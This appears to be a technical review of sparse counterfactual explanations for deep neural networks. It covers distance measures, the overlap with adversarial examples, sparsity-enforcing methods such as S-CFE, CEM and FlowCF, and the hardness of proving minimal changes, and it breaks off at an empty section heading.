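# Sparse counterfactual explanations for deep neural networks in high-dimensional data

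## What a counterfactual explanation is and what counts as few changes

When a bank's model turns down a loan application, a counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to approve it. The standard example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). An applicant with an annual income of £30,000 is told, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." This explanation gives one fact about the applicant and the value at which the decision would have changed, without describing how the model works. The applicant can work towards that value, or dispute the decision if the bank has the income wrong. Wachter and colleagues had the European Union's data protection law in mind, and they wanted explanations that people could use without the bank having to open up its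 model.

Counterfactual explanations are attractive for deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple numerical units, because nobody can read reasons from a network's millions of internal weights. But the inputs are often very large. A photograph, for example, enters the network as many thousands of numbers, and a counterfactual that changes all of them slightly may be correct but useless to a reader. A sparse counterfactual changes only a few of these numbers.

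The factual input is the input whose classification we want to explain, and the counterfactual is an altered version of it that the model puts in another class. The changed set is the set of features (the separate entries of the input) in which the two differ. For the refused applicant, the changed set contains only income.

### The formulation of 2017

Training a network ordinarily means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues turned this around: they held the weights fixed and adjusted the input. Write x for the factual input, x′ for the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) for the model's output on it and y′ for the output one would like to see. The search is for the x′ that minimises

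λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the output equals the target and grows with the square of the gap. If it were the only term, any input with the right output would be a solution, however far it was from the applicant's case. The second term is the distance from the factual input, and minimizing it alone would leave that input unchanged. The number λ sets how much extra distance is acceptable for a given improvement in the output. Wachter and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output was close enough to the target. They repeated the search from several random starting points because it can get stuck in a poor solution.

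For the distance they proposed

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k: find the median of the feature in the data, note how far each person lies from it, and take the median of those gaps. Dividing by it puts pounds, years and exam points on a common scale, so that a change counts as small if people differ widely on that feature anyway. Medians also keep a few extreme values from distorting the scale. (A feature on which more than half of the people agree has a deviation of zero and needs separate treatment.) The absolute values in the numerator, where one might have expected squares, are there to keep the changed set small.

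Wachter and colleagues tested how the choice of distance affects counterfactuals for a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grade average, entrance exam score, and race. They looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. One student, predicted to do better than average, had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared differences, the search returned an absurd grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. This distance treats a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point, although grades span a few points and exam scores span dozens. Rescaling by the standard deviation gave a believable grade average of 3.5 and exam score of 33.1, but still changed both features. The weighted absolute distance changed only the exam score, lowering it to 32.4.

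The same distance also produced explanations that changed few features on a diabetes database with eight features. One woman would have reached the chosen risk score with a different insulin level alone, and another with different insulin and glucose levels.

### Validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility, actionability

A grade average of −1.6 satisfied the formula but made no sense. Later work has added requirements to rule out such answers. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) reviewed 39 papers in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* and showed how each requirement is added to the formula, either as an extra term or as a constraint on the search space.

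Validity is whether the altered input receives the desired class. Proximity is how small the changes are in total, and sparsity is how few features change. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats these three as the fundamental properties, though it calls proximity "similarity", and lists seven extended ones, two of which matter most here.

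A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real data of the target class. Measuring this requires a model of real data, and researchers use different ones. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of counterfactual methods, fits a density model to the data and computes how probable the counterfactual is under it. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and rebuild them, and treats a counterfactual with a large rebuilding error as an outlier.

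A counterfactual is actionable if the person concerned could make the proposed changes. For both black students in the law-school sample, the search returned a counterfactual with a higher exam score and race changed to white. Nobody can act on that, but it is good evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Methods meant to give advice usually hold features like race fixed. In *Fair Recourse for All*, users specify which features they are willing to change.

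With all of this included, the objective in Verma and colleagues' review becomes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X), with x′ restricted to A

where g penalises the number of changes, l penalises distance from the training data X, and A contains only inputs that the person could reach.

The terms conflict, and when Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets, no method was best on every measure. Among methods that explain single decisions, CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, DiCE produced the sparsest, and PPCEF and CCHVAE produced the ones that best matched the data. DiCE's sparse counterfactuals tended to lie in regions with less real data. The benchmark reports sparsity as the fraction of features changed, so a low figure means a sparse counterfactual. None of the datasets has more than 64 features, so it is unclear how the methods would rank on photographs.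 Measures also vary a good deal. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that propose or use metrics for explanations of all kinds, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

Wachter and colleagues' definition requires all other variables to stay as they were. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that some such condition is unavoidable. They treat an explanation as a set of new feature values and show that no method can always return an answer, use only values that the factual input lacks, and also guarantee that every input with those values gets a different class. An income of £45,000 would have been enough for this applicant, given their other entries, but another applicant may need more.

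### Three distances and 10,000 pixels

Proximity and sparsity both describe small changes, and on a table with three columns they rarely come far apart. On an image they can come apart completely. Which one a method pursues depends on its distance:

- The ℓ0 distance is the number of features that differ, in other words the size of the changed set. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, define sparsity this way, and call a counterfactual optimal if no input of another class differs from the factual input in fewer features.
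- The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes. Wachter and colleagues' distance is an ℓ1 distance with a weight on each feature.
- The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose one reads an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If the score must move by 1 to reach the other class, we can shift every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that moves the score toward that class (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1), or we can move just 100 pixels in that direction from one end of the brightness range to the other (100 × 1 × 0.01 = 1).

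| | every pixel by 0.01 | 100 pixels by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| ℓ1 | 100 | 100 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 10 |

The dense change is ten times smaller than the sparse one in ℓ2 distance. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so moving a single pixel across its whole range produces the same ℓ2 distance as moving 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. The sparse change is a hundred times smaller in ℓ0 count, and no smaller count is possible because one pixel can contribute at most 0.01 to the score. The two changes are equal in ℓ1 distance.

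That tie arises because the weights are equal, even though Wachter and colleagues chose ℓ1 for its sparsity. Suppose 100 of the pixels had weights of size 0.011. The smallest change by ℓ1 would then alter only 91 of those pixels, since they affect the score more for the same distance. The smallest change by ℓ2 would still alter all 10,000 pixels, moving the strong ones by about 0.011 and the rest by about 0.010. Minimising ℓ1 therefore yields few changes when some features affect the score more than others per unit of distance. The sparsity is a by-product, and it weakens when influence is spread evenly across features.

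The ℓ0 count ignores the size of each change, so a pixel altered by a millionth counts as much as one turned from black to white. It is also hard to minimise for a network. For the linear classifier, one could rank the pixels by how far each can move the score and change them in that order. In a network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so this method may not give the smallest set. Trying every single pixel, then every pair and so on is infeasible, because the number of ways to choose 100 pixels out of 10,000 has 242 digits.

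### Adversarial examples

The dense change in the table uses a shift of 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Hardly anyone would notice it, but it is enough to change the class. If the picture showed a cat before, it still does, so the classifier is now wrong. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier errs, although the change means nothing to a human.

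Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why large inputs are prone to this. If each of n features moves by ε in the worst direction, and the weights have average size m, the score of a linear classifier moves by ε · m · n. The effect grows with n, though no feature changes by more than ε. With 100 pixels and the same weights, shifting every pixel by 0.01 would have moved the score by 0.01. With a million pixels, a shift of 0.0001 would move it by 1. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Shifting every pixel by 0.25, which leaves the digits readable, raised the error rate to 99 percent. A shift of 0.007 was enough to change a deep network's classification of a photograph.

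Researchers dispute how far the linear account applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its premise that a network behaves linearly near an input, and found the opposite. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to regions where training data are scarce, or to patterns that predict the class well but that people do not use. The sum of many small contributions fully explains adversarial examples in linear models, but only partly explains them in deep networks.

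The same formula produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought it differed in two ways, because the attacks in the literature used distances that spread the change over many features, and because the resulting images fell slightly outside the range of real ones. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both explanations of the difference. Against the first, they point to attacks that alter a single pixel, a change that a viewer can plainly see but that explains nothing. Against the second, they note that adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They argue that the difference is whether the changed features carry meaning, as income does and the redness of one pixel does not. *A Simple Explanation for the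 Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) supports the first objection with a theoretical argument that adversarial examples altering only a few entries arise naturally when a high-dimensional space is divided among a limited number of classes.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, uses a different criterion: an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier never erred, altering a three until it reads as a nine would still give a good counterfactual, but no adversarial example could exist. In his second case, a loan applicant gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she has. This changes only one feature, and anyone can understand that feature, yet the bank is fooled, which counts against Browne and Swift's criterion. However, applying Freiesleben's own criterion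 requires someone who knows the right answer for the altered input, because the model cannot supply it.

In practice, research on counterfactual explanations overlaps heavily with research on adversarial examples. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from each field are equivalent, and derives bounds on how far apart their solutions can be. Changing only a few features therefore doesn't guarantee that the change is meaningful. For this reason, *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses robust classifiers, which are trained so that small, meaningless changes rarely alter the decision.

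### What to count

Counting changes requires a unit. The natural unit is a column in a table and a word in a document. In an image, it could be a pixel, a region of many pixels, or a concept such as the presence of a beard.

Whether a change to the 10,000-pixel image is sparse depends on what is counted. If the image is a square of 100 by 100 pixels, it can be divided into 100 blocks of 10 by 10. If the 100 altered pixels fill one block, the sparse change affects a single region. If they are scattered, one to a block, it affects all 100 regions and is as dense as possible by that count. If every weight is positive, the dense counterfactual raises all 10,000 pixels by 0.01, which makes the picture slightly brighter. This alters every pixel, but someone who counts concepts would call it one change.

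Tabular data has this problem too. Software often stores a category such as marital status as a row of zeros and ones, so one change of status flips two entries. Columns can also depend on one another. Verma and colleagues give the example of earning a new degree, which takes time. A counterfactual that alters only the education column changes one feature, but it describes an impossible person unless age increases too. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treated features as independent because they considered an accurate causal model hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson.

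For images, Browne and Swift would count changes to the network's hidden units instead of changes to the input. In their hypothetical example, a hidden unit responds to hubcaps, and the explanation is that the network would have classified the image as a car instead of a building if that unit had been more active. This counterfactual changes only one unit, and a person can understand it. They concede that the example is contrived, because many units don't respond to any single thing that people have a word for.

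The argument for few changes, whatever unit they are counted in, is that people find short explanations easier to follow. Researchers have since tested this claim in user studies.

### Ways of keeping the changes few

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers slightly in whichever direction lowers the objective. Gradient descent can't minimize the ℓ0 count directly, because the count stays constant until a feature returns exactly to its original value, then drops by one. Researchers have found several ways around this.

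A penalty adds a term to the objective that grows with the amount of change, most often the ℓ1 distance, as in *ACE* (2025). A hard limit fixes in advance how much may change, and the method looks for the best counterfactual within that budget. Boreiko and colleagues prefer a hard limit because a budget has a plain interpretation and the penalty's weight, λ, does not. Exact optimisation uses a solver that can prove no smaller change exists, provided the model is piecewise linear, as a ReLU network is (its units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). Search with pruning changes features until the class flips, then restores them to their original values as long as the new classification holds. A trained generator is a second network that learns once, from many examples, to produce counterfactuals with few changes, so it needs no new search for each input. A mask restricts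 changes to marked parts of the input. A concept edit changes a few coordinates in a latent space, the compressed internal description from which a generative model produces the whole image, instead of editing pixels directly.

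## Handwritten digits: penalties and limits on the number of changed pixels

A penalty and a hard limit are two of the simplest ways to keep the number of changed pixels small. *S-CFE* (Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares them on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers. The paper's running example is changing a 9 into a 4. With a hard limit, the S-CFE method changed 25 pixels per image, while another method that relies on a penalty changed 118 on average.

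### The contrastive explanation method of 2018

The penalty is the older idea. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) were among the first to apply it to deep networks, in *Explanations based on the Missing*. Their inspiration came from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu. Sputum and chills would have suggested pneumonia, so their absence is part of the reason for the diagnosis. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such features pertinent negatives. In a digit, an absent feature is a black pixel, and a pertinent negative is a set of black pixels that would change the class if they were brighter. For example, the network classifies one 3 as a 5 once a short horizontal line is added at the top. A pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual in which pixels may get brighter but never darker.

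Write δ for the change to the factual input x. The contrastive explanation method minimises

c · loss(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ · ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The loss is the score of the original class minus the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms, the ℓ1 distance and the squared ℓ2 distance, together form an elastic net penalty. The last term penalises images that AE, an autoencoder trained on digits, rebuilds badly. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran nine rounds of 1,000 steps for each image and raised c tenfold after each round that failed to change the class.

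They tested the method on a convolutional network (a network that scans an image with small filters) with an accuracy of 99.4 percent. Every pertinent negative changed the class. The autoencoder term made the digits more plausible and the added strokes easier to recognise, but it also made the strokes thicker, which meant changing more pixels. For instance, the horizontal line that turned a 4 into a 9 was much more pronounced with the autoencoder.

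The loss accepts any class other than the original one, so a user cannot ask for a particular result. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the method on a company's invoices, where one medium-risk invoice could have moved to low or high risk. The method moved it to high risk because that required a smaller change. Changing a 9 to a 4 has a second obstacle, because the top of the loop has to be erased by darkening pixels, which the method does not allow.

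### Soft and hard thresholding

The classification loss and the squared distance are smooth, so gradient descent can handle them. The sparsity term has a kink or a jump at zero change, which is exactly where most features should end up. Both the 2018 method and S-CFE therefore use a proximal gradient method, which alternates between two operations:

1. Take a step along the gradient of the smooth terms and ignore sparsity. This gives a proposed change v.
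2. Replace v by the change u that minimises ½‖u − v‖² + t · s(u), where s is the sparsity term and t is larger when sparsity has more weight.

The second operation looks for a sparse alternative close to the proposal. For a three-pixel proposal v = (0.9, −0.4, 0.1), the result is (0.6, −0.1, 0) if s is the ℓ1 distance and t is 0.3. If the method instead allows at most one pixel to change and adds no other penalty, the result is (0.9, 0, 0).

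The ℓ1 result comes from soft thresholding, which moves every entry 0.3 closer to zero and stops at zero. Reducing the first pixel's change from 0.9 lowers the ℓ1 penalty by 0.3 per unit of reduction, however large the change still is. It also raises the penalty for departing from the proposal, at a rate that starts at zero and grows with the distance from the proposal. The two rates are equal after a reduction of 0.3. The second pixel's change also shrinks by 0.3, while the third reaches zero before the rates are equal. ℓ1 therefore can't remove small changes without also shrinking large ones.

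A hard limit doesn't penalize the size of a change, so once the first pixel is in the changed set, reducing its change would only take it further from the proposal. A penalty on the number of changed entries also leaves large changes at full size. Its operator, known as hard thresholding, keeps an entry only if ½v² exceeds t, where v is the proposed change and t is the penalty per changed entry. With t at 0.3, the values of ½v² for the three pixels are 0.405, 0.08 and 0.005, so only the first is kept, again at its full 0.9. With a penalty, however, one doesn't know in advance how many entries will be kept, as one does with a limit.

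The shrinkage also increases the number of changed pixels. A pixel at 0.6 usually moves the classifier less than the same pixel at 0.9, so other pixels have to change to make up the difference. The squared distance in the smooth part also favours many small changes over a few large ones. Sadiku and colleagues also tried a compromise, a penalty on the square roots of the changes. A square root rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so this penalty removes small changes and shrinks large ones only a little.

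S-CFE runs 200 rounds of the two operations. To speed up the search, each round starts slightly beyond the last point, in the direction of the last move.

### At most m changes within the allowed ranges

A pixel can't be brighter than white, so the second operation has to respect the allowed range of each feature as well as the limit. Sadiku and colleagues took the rule for this from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, who had worked it out for attacks that alter few pixels. Let dᵢ be the proposed change to feature i, measured from the factual input. Let cᵢ be what remains of that change after one moves the proposed value to the nearest allowed value. The gain from keeping the change is

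gainᵢ = dᵢ² − (dᵢ − cᵢ)²

The first term is the squared error from restoring the original value, and the second is the squared error from keeping the allowed part of the change. The rule sets the m features with the largest gains to their allowed values and restores all other features to their original values.

The rule doesn't always select the pixel with the largest proposed change. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and only one pixel may change. A grey pixel at 0.5 has a proposed increase of 0.9, but only 0.5 of it fits within the range, so the gain is 0.9² − 0.4² = 0.65. A black pixel has a proposed increase of 0.85, which fits entirely, so its gain is 0.85² = 0.7225 and the rule changes this pixel instead. If a pixel is already white and the proposed change would brighten it, the gain is zero.

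Sadiku and colleagues write this rule with a 0 for the features outside the changed set, where Croce and Hein use the original value. Zero is correct if the variables are differences from the factual input. Their algorithm starts from a vector of zeros, which fits that reading. If the variables are pixel values, the rule as written would turn every white pixel outside the changed set black. An implementation should therefore leave those features at their original values.

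### Steering towards real digits

A limit on its own does nothing to make a 9 look like a 4. When Sadiku and colleagues used only the limit, the results resembled adversarial examples, and when they used only a plausibility term, the results were unrealistic in another way and changed many pixels. S-CFE combines them. The plausibility term goes into the smooth part of the objective, so it has to be differentiable, and they tried three versions:

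- **Kernel density.** Put a bell-shaped bump on every correctly classified training example of the target class and average the heights of the bumps at the candidate x. With m examples xᵢ and bump width σ, this is (1/m) · Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). Nearby examples pull on the candidate, and distant ones have almost no effect.
- **Gaussian mixture.** Describe the target class by several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, shape and weight, and add up their densities at the candidate.
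- **Nearest neighbours.** Find the three to five target-class examples nearest to the factual input, average them with more weight on examples in crowded regions, and penalise the candidate's distance from that average.

The nearest-neighbour term comes from *Density-based reliable and robust explainer for counterfactual explanation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The term works only with a small number of neighbours. When Sadiku and colleagues raised the number to 10 and then 24 in a two-dimensional example, the neighbours' average fell in the empty space between clusters of real data.

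They judged plausibility afterwards with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The reach from a point x to a neighbour x′ is the distance between them or the distance from x′ to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. The local density of x is one divided by its average reach to its k nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of x. If the average reach is 3 for the candidate and 2 for each of its neighbours, the factor is (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5. Values near 1 are typical of ordinary data, and by convention a point with a value above 1.5 is an outlier.

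### The results on digits and small tables

Sadiku and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST and explained its decisions on 1,000 test images. They also used two small tabular datasets, with 100 test points each. In Boston Housing, the task is to predict from 12 features whether the median house value in a district exceeds a threshold. In Wine, it is to predict the class of a wine from 13 features. The networks for the tabular data had two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, and all the classifiers were more than 95 percent accurate.

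The main comparison was with DCFE, the method of Zhang and colleagues. It combines the nearest-neighbour term with an ℓ1 penalty, which makes it a special case of S-CFE that uses soft thresholding instead of a limit on the number of changed pixels. The 2018 method was included only in the experiments on tabular data, because it can't target a chosen digit on MNIST.

| Data | Method | Valid (%) | Features changed | Local outlier factor | Seconds per 100 |
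|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | S-CFE, mixture | 99.1 | 25 | 1.21 | 55.3 |
| MNIST | S-CFE, neighbours | 99.8 | 25 | 1.30 | 13.1 |
| MNIST | DCFE | 99.3 | 118 | 1.32 | 11.8 |
| Housing | S-CFE, kernel | 100 | 2 | 1.23 | 12.7 |
| Housing | S-CFE, mixture | 100 | 2 | 1.12 | 13.3 |
| Housing | S-CFE, neighbours | 100 | 2 | 1.17 | 5.85 |
| Housing | DCFE | 100 | 6.86 | 1.27 | 5.33 |
| Housing | 2018 method | 94 | 2.99 | 1.36 | 7.51 |

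On Wine, S-CFE changed two features, the 2018 method 5.14 and DCFE 7.13, and all of them had outlier factors close to 1.

The most informative comparison on MNIST is between S-CFE with the nearest-neighbour term and DCFE, since they differ only in how they enforce sparsity. The hard limit cut the number of changed pixels from 118 to 25, with about the same validity, plausibility and running time. Sadiku and colleagues also varied only the sparsity operator while using the mixture term. The ℓ1 penalty changed 115 pixels, the square-root penalty 77.4 and the hard limit 25. The outlier factor also improved, falling from 1.47 to 1.34 to 1.21. With the nearest-neighbour term, however, the square-root penalty gave the best outlier factor, 1.20, while changing 80.9 pixels, so the sparsest digits were not always the most plausible.

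ℓ1 did much better on linear classifiers. There the comparison was with a method that Artelt and Hammer published in 2020, which uses an ℓ1 distance. It changed 1.13 features on Housing and 1.37 on Wine, against one feature for S-CFE, and its counterfactuals were closer to the factual inputs. But these counts say little about the number of original columns. Sadiku and colleagues had first compressed each table to eight principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the columns. Changing a single component can change every column in the table.

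### What the 25 pixels prove

Sadiku and colleagues chose the limits of 25 pixels and two features before running the search. The standard deviation of the count is zero, so every counterfactual changed as many as the limit allowed, even for images where fewer pixels might have been enough. The experiment shows that changing 25 pixels is nearly always enough to reach the target class, but not how many changes are necessary. A pruning step at the end might have reduced the number. DCFE's count of 118 depends on the weight of its penalty, and a heavier penalty would have given fewer changes, perhaps with lower validity.

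The search is not guaranteed to find the best 25 pixels either. There are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 25 pixels out of 784. Under mild conditions, the proximal gradient method converges to a critical point, where its two operations produce no further movement. There may be many such points, and another set of pixels might give a closer or more plausible counterfactual. Mixed-integer solvers can prove that no smaller change would work, but they need much more computation.

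The outlier factor is limited evidence of plausibility, because Sadiku and colleagues define it using neighbours from the whole dataset, whatever their class. A 9 with 25 altered pixels is still close to a real 9, and probably to other 9s, so it could get a good score without resembling any 4. The density under the Gaussian mixtures is a better check, because each mixture describes a single class. The limit also does better than the penalty on this measure, with −1,075 against −1,122 (higher is better) when both use the nearest-neighbour term. Nobody asked people whether the altered digits looked like the target.

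The reported distances also seem too large for the number of features changed. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as the paper states, changing 25 of them can give an ℓ2 distance of at most 5, but the reported average is 6.74 with the mixture term and 7.04 with nearest neighbours. On Housing, changing two features scaled to the same range can give at most 1.41, but the reported averages are between 2.59 and 3.64. Either the distances are on another scale or some of the changes left the allowed range. This affects the claim that S-CFE stays close to the factual input, but not the counts of changed features.

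Sparse changes are also easy to find in MNIST because the images are small, the digits are centred, and all the information is in a few bright strokes on a black background. All three plausibility terms measure distances between raw pixel values. This works reasonably well for centred digits but less well for photographs, since two photographs of the same dog can differ at nearly every pixel.

### Differentiable substitutes for the count

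S-CFE's limit requires a special operator after every gradient step. An ordinary optimiser can't minimise the number of changes if it is simply added to the objective, because that number stays constant until a feature is exactly back at its original value, so its gradient is zero.

Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, nevertheless include such a count in their objective, which they minimise with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. They count a feature as changed if it has moved by at least a tolerance ε. This doesn't give Adam a gradient to follow, because the count is still flat on both sides of the tolerance. On a table of credit applications, GradCFA changed 18 percent of the features, while the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues, which has no term for the count, changed only 10 percent. However, GradCFA also has to make its counterfactuals plausible and varied, and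 it did better on both of those measures. Still, in the first counterfactual that Sanderson and colleagues print for a fetal heart recording, all 22 continuous features differ from the factual input, some of them by tiny amounts.

Their ablation study (a test that switches parts of a method on and off) complicates this. Adding the count to an objective with only validity and proximity made no difference on a table of obesity levels but reduced the share of changed features from 51 to 31 percent on the fetal recordings. The gradient of the count can't explain the improvement. A possible explanation is that GradCFA adds noise and restarts when the total objective is still too high, and finally returns the set with the lowest total. The count can affect that choice even though it doesn't affect the individual steps.

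Two papers from 2026 replace the count with something that has a slope. In Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, a change of size a contributes

σ(a) = 2 / (1 + exp(−10a)) − 1

This penalty is 0 for no change, 0.46 for a change of 0.1 and 0.99 for a change of 0.5. It counts each large change as roughly 1 and still pulls small changes towards zero. Because it is nearly flat at 0.5, it hardly shrinks large changes, unlike ℓ1.

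Kuriabov and colleagues then add up these contributions over pairs of features:

Σ Wᵢⱼ · σ(|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|) · σ(|xⱼ − x′ⱼ|)

The weight Wᵢⱼ is small when features i and j are closely related. In a table, these are strongly correlated features, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and in an image they are pixels close to each other. With the paper's settings, changing two adjacent pixels gives a penalty of about 0.12, and changing two pixels that are ten apart gives almost exactly 1. A compact stroke is therefore penalized much less than the same number of scattered pixels. Unlike a count of changed features, this penalty is zero for a single change, because there is no pair, and each further change adds more when many unrelated features have already changed.

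The substitute only brings changes close to zero, so Kuriabov and colleagues undo the smallest ones afterwards. For standardised tables, they use a cut-off of 0.05. For images, they try cut-offs of one to ten brightness steps and use the largest one that preserves the new class.

They tested the penalty on seven tabular datasets, using examples that a small network had misclassified and searching for changes that would make it predict the correct class. On digits of 8 by 8 pixels, the version based on correlations changed an average of 2.7 of the 64 pixels. A smooth substitute that doesn't use pairs of features, combined with the squared distance, changed 21.8, and the squared distance alone changed 55.3. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the three methods changed 7.5, 16.7 and 28.2 features. The advantage was smaller where features are only weakly related, and on a dataset of speech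 sounds, a baseline that tries many combinations of penalty weights changed slightly fewer features (2.0 against 2.4). These averages cover only the cases in the middle of each method's range of distances. Misclassified examples may also be easy cases, because many lie close to the boundary of the correct class.

There is less evidence on full-size MNIST images. Kuriabov and colleagues show five misclassified digits, on which the pairwise penalty changed compact groups of pixels on or near the strokes, while the 2018 method and a plain ℓ0 substitute made more scattered or more extensive changes. For photographs of flowers, they used a different version that leaves out the pairwise terms and penalizes changes less near the edges of objects. On 50 misclassified photographs, this version changed far fewer pixels than the 2018 method.

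In another experiment in the same paper, Kuriabov and colleagues took 100 MNIST images and checked which classes each one could reach within a fixed limit on the combined pairwise penalty and squared distance. Their measure of vulnerability runs from 0 to 0.9 when there are ten classes. For a convolutional network it was 0.28 with the smallest limit and 0.90 with the largest, so the network's prediction could be changed from any digit to any other. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, reached only 0.027 with the largest limit, although the search for it was indirect and may have missed some ways to change the class. When a network's predictions are this easy to change, a compact and valid counterfactual for a digit may still be an adversarial example.

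Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, use gates instead. They train one network to move an input towards the target class and a second network to give each feature a gate g between 0 and 1. The counterfactual value of a feature is

(1 − g) · original value + g · proposed value

During training, the sum of the gates replaces the count. The sum has a slope everywhere, so the second network can learn which gates to close without losing the new class. To produce an explanation, the method rounds every gate to 0 or 1. A closed gate leaves its feature exactly at its original value. Setting a gate to 0 protects a feature that a person can't change.

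On six tables, FlowCF changed 29 percent of the numerical features, while DiCE, the best of six rivals, changed 89 percent. Part of that gap arises because the comparison counts any difference as a change, and several of the rivals almost never return a number to exactly its original value. But FlowCF's changes were also 70 percent smaller on average than those of the closest rival, which small leftover differences can't explain.

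The figure also leaves out categorical features. FlowCF changed 39 percent of these and DiCE 14.5 percent. On the Adult census table, which has four numerical and eight categorical features, that comes to about 4.9 changes per person in total for FlowCF and 3.2 for DiCE. FlowCF made fewer total changes on the other three mixed tables. FlowCF doesn't use the classifier when it produces an explanation, so it can't check whether the counterfactual changes the classifier's prediction. On average, 94 percent of its counterfactuals were valid, but on a table of credit card defaults only 84 percent were, compared with 100 percent for DiCE.

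## Small ReLU networks: proving that no smaller change exists

To prove that the 25 pixels Sadiku and colleagues changed are the fewest possible for a given image, one would have to show that no change to any set of 24 pixels would change the class. This would cover smaller sets too, since pixels in the set may keep their values. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose 24 of the 784 pixels, and each set takes more than one trial because its pixels can take any combination of brightness values.

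### How hard the problem is

The proof takes little computation for simple models such as the perceptron, a linear classifier that compares its score with a threshold. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that one can find the smallest number of changes for a perceptron in time proportional to the number of features.

Networks with several layers are much harder. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. When distance is the number of changed features, the problem is hard because layers of ReLU units can compute any logical formula on yes/no inputs. Given a formula and an input that makes it false, a method that always finds the smallest set of changes that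 makes it true, or reports that there is none, would also determine whether any input makes the formula true. Determining this is the standard example of a problem with no known fast solution.

Blanc and colleagues treat the model as a black box: their algorithm submits inputs and sees only the resulting classes. With high probability it finds every changed set of the smallest size. If the model has d features and the smallest counterfactual changes k of them, the number of queries is at most

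S^O(k) · log d

where O(k) means at most a constant times k. S is the model's sensitivity, the largest number of features that could each change the class of some input on their own. Trying all sets in order of size takes roughly dᵏ queries. With 784 pixels there are already 80 million sets of three.

The saving comes from an imaginary decision tree that gives the same answers as the model by checking one feature at a time. If changing a single feature alters the class, the tree must check that feature on the path that the factual input follows, so the algorithm can ignore all the others. For two changes, it follows the path of each input with one altered feature and looks at the features on those paths. It builds only these few paths of the tree. Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Methods that alter a single feature between one query and the next may need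 far more queries, about d even when one change is enough.

However, the guarantee holds only for monotone models, in which raising a feature's value can push the decision in only one direction. Most neural networks are not monotone. For example, brightening a pixel may make a digit look more like a 4 or less like one, depending on the other pixels. A proof for an ordinary network therefore has to use the network's weights.

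### Writing the network as inequalities

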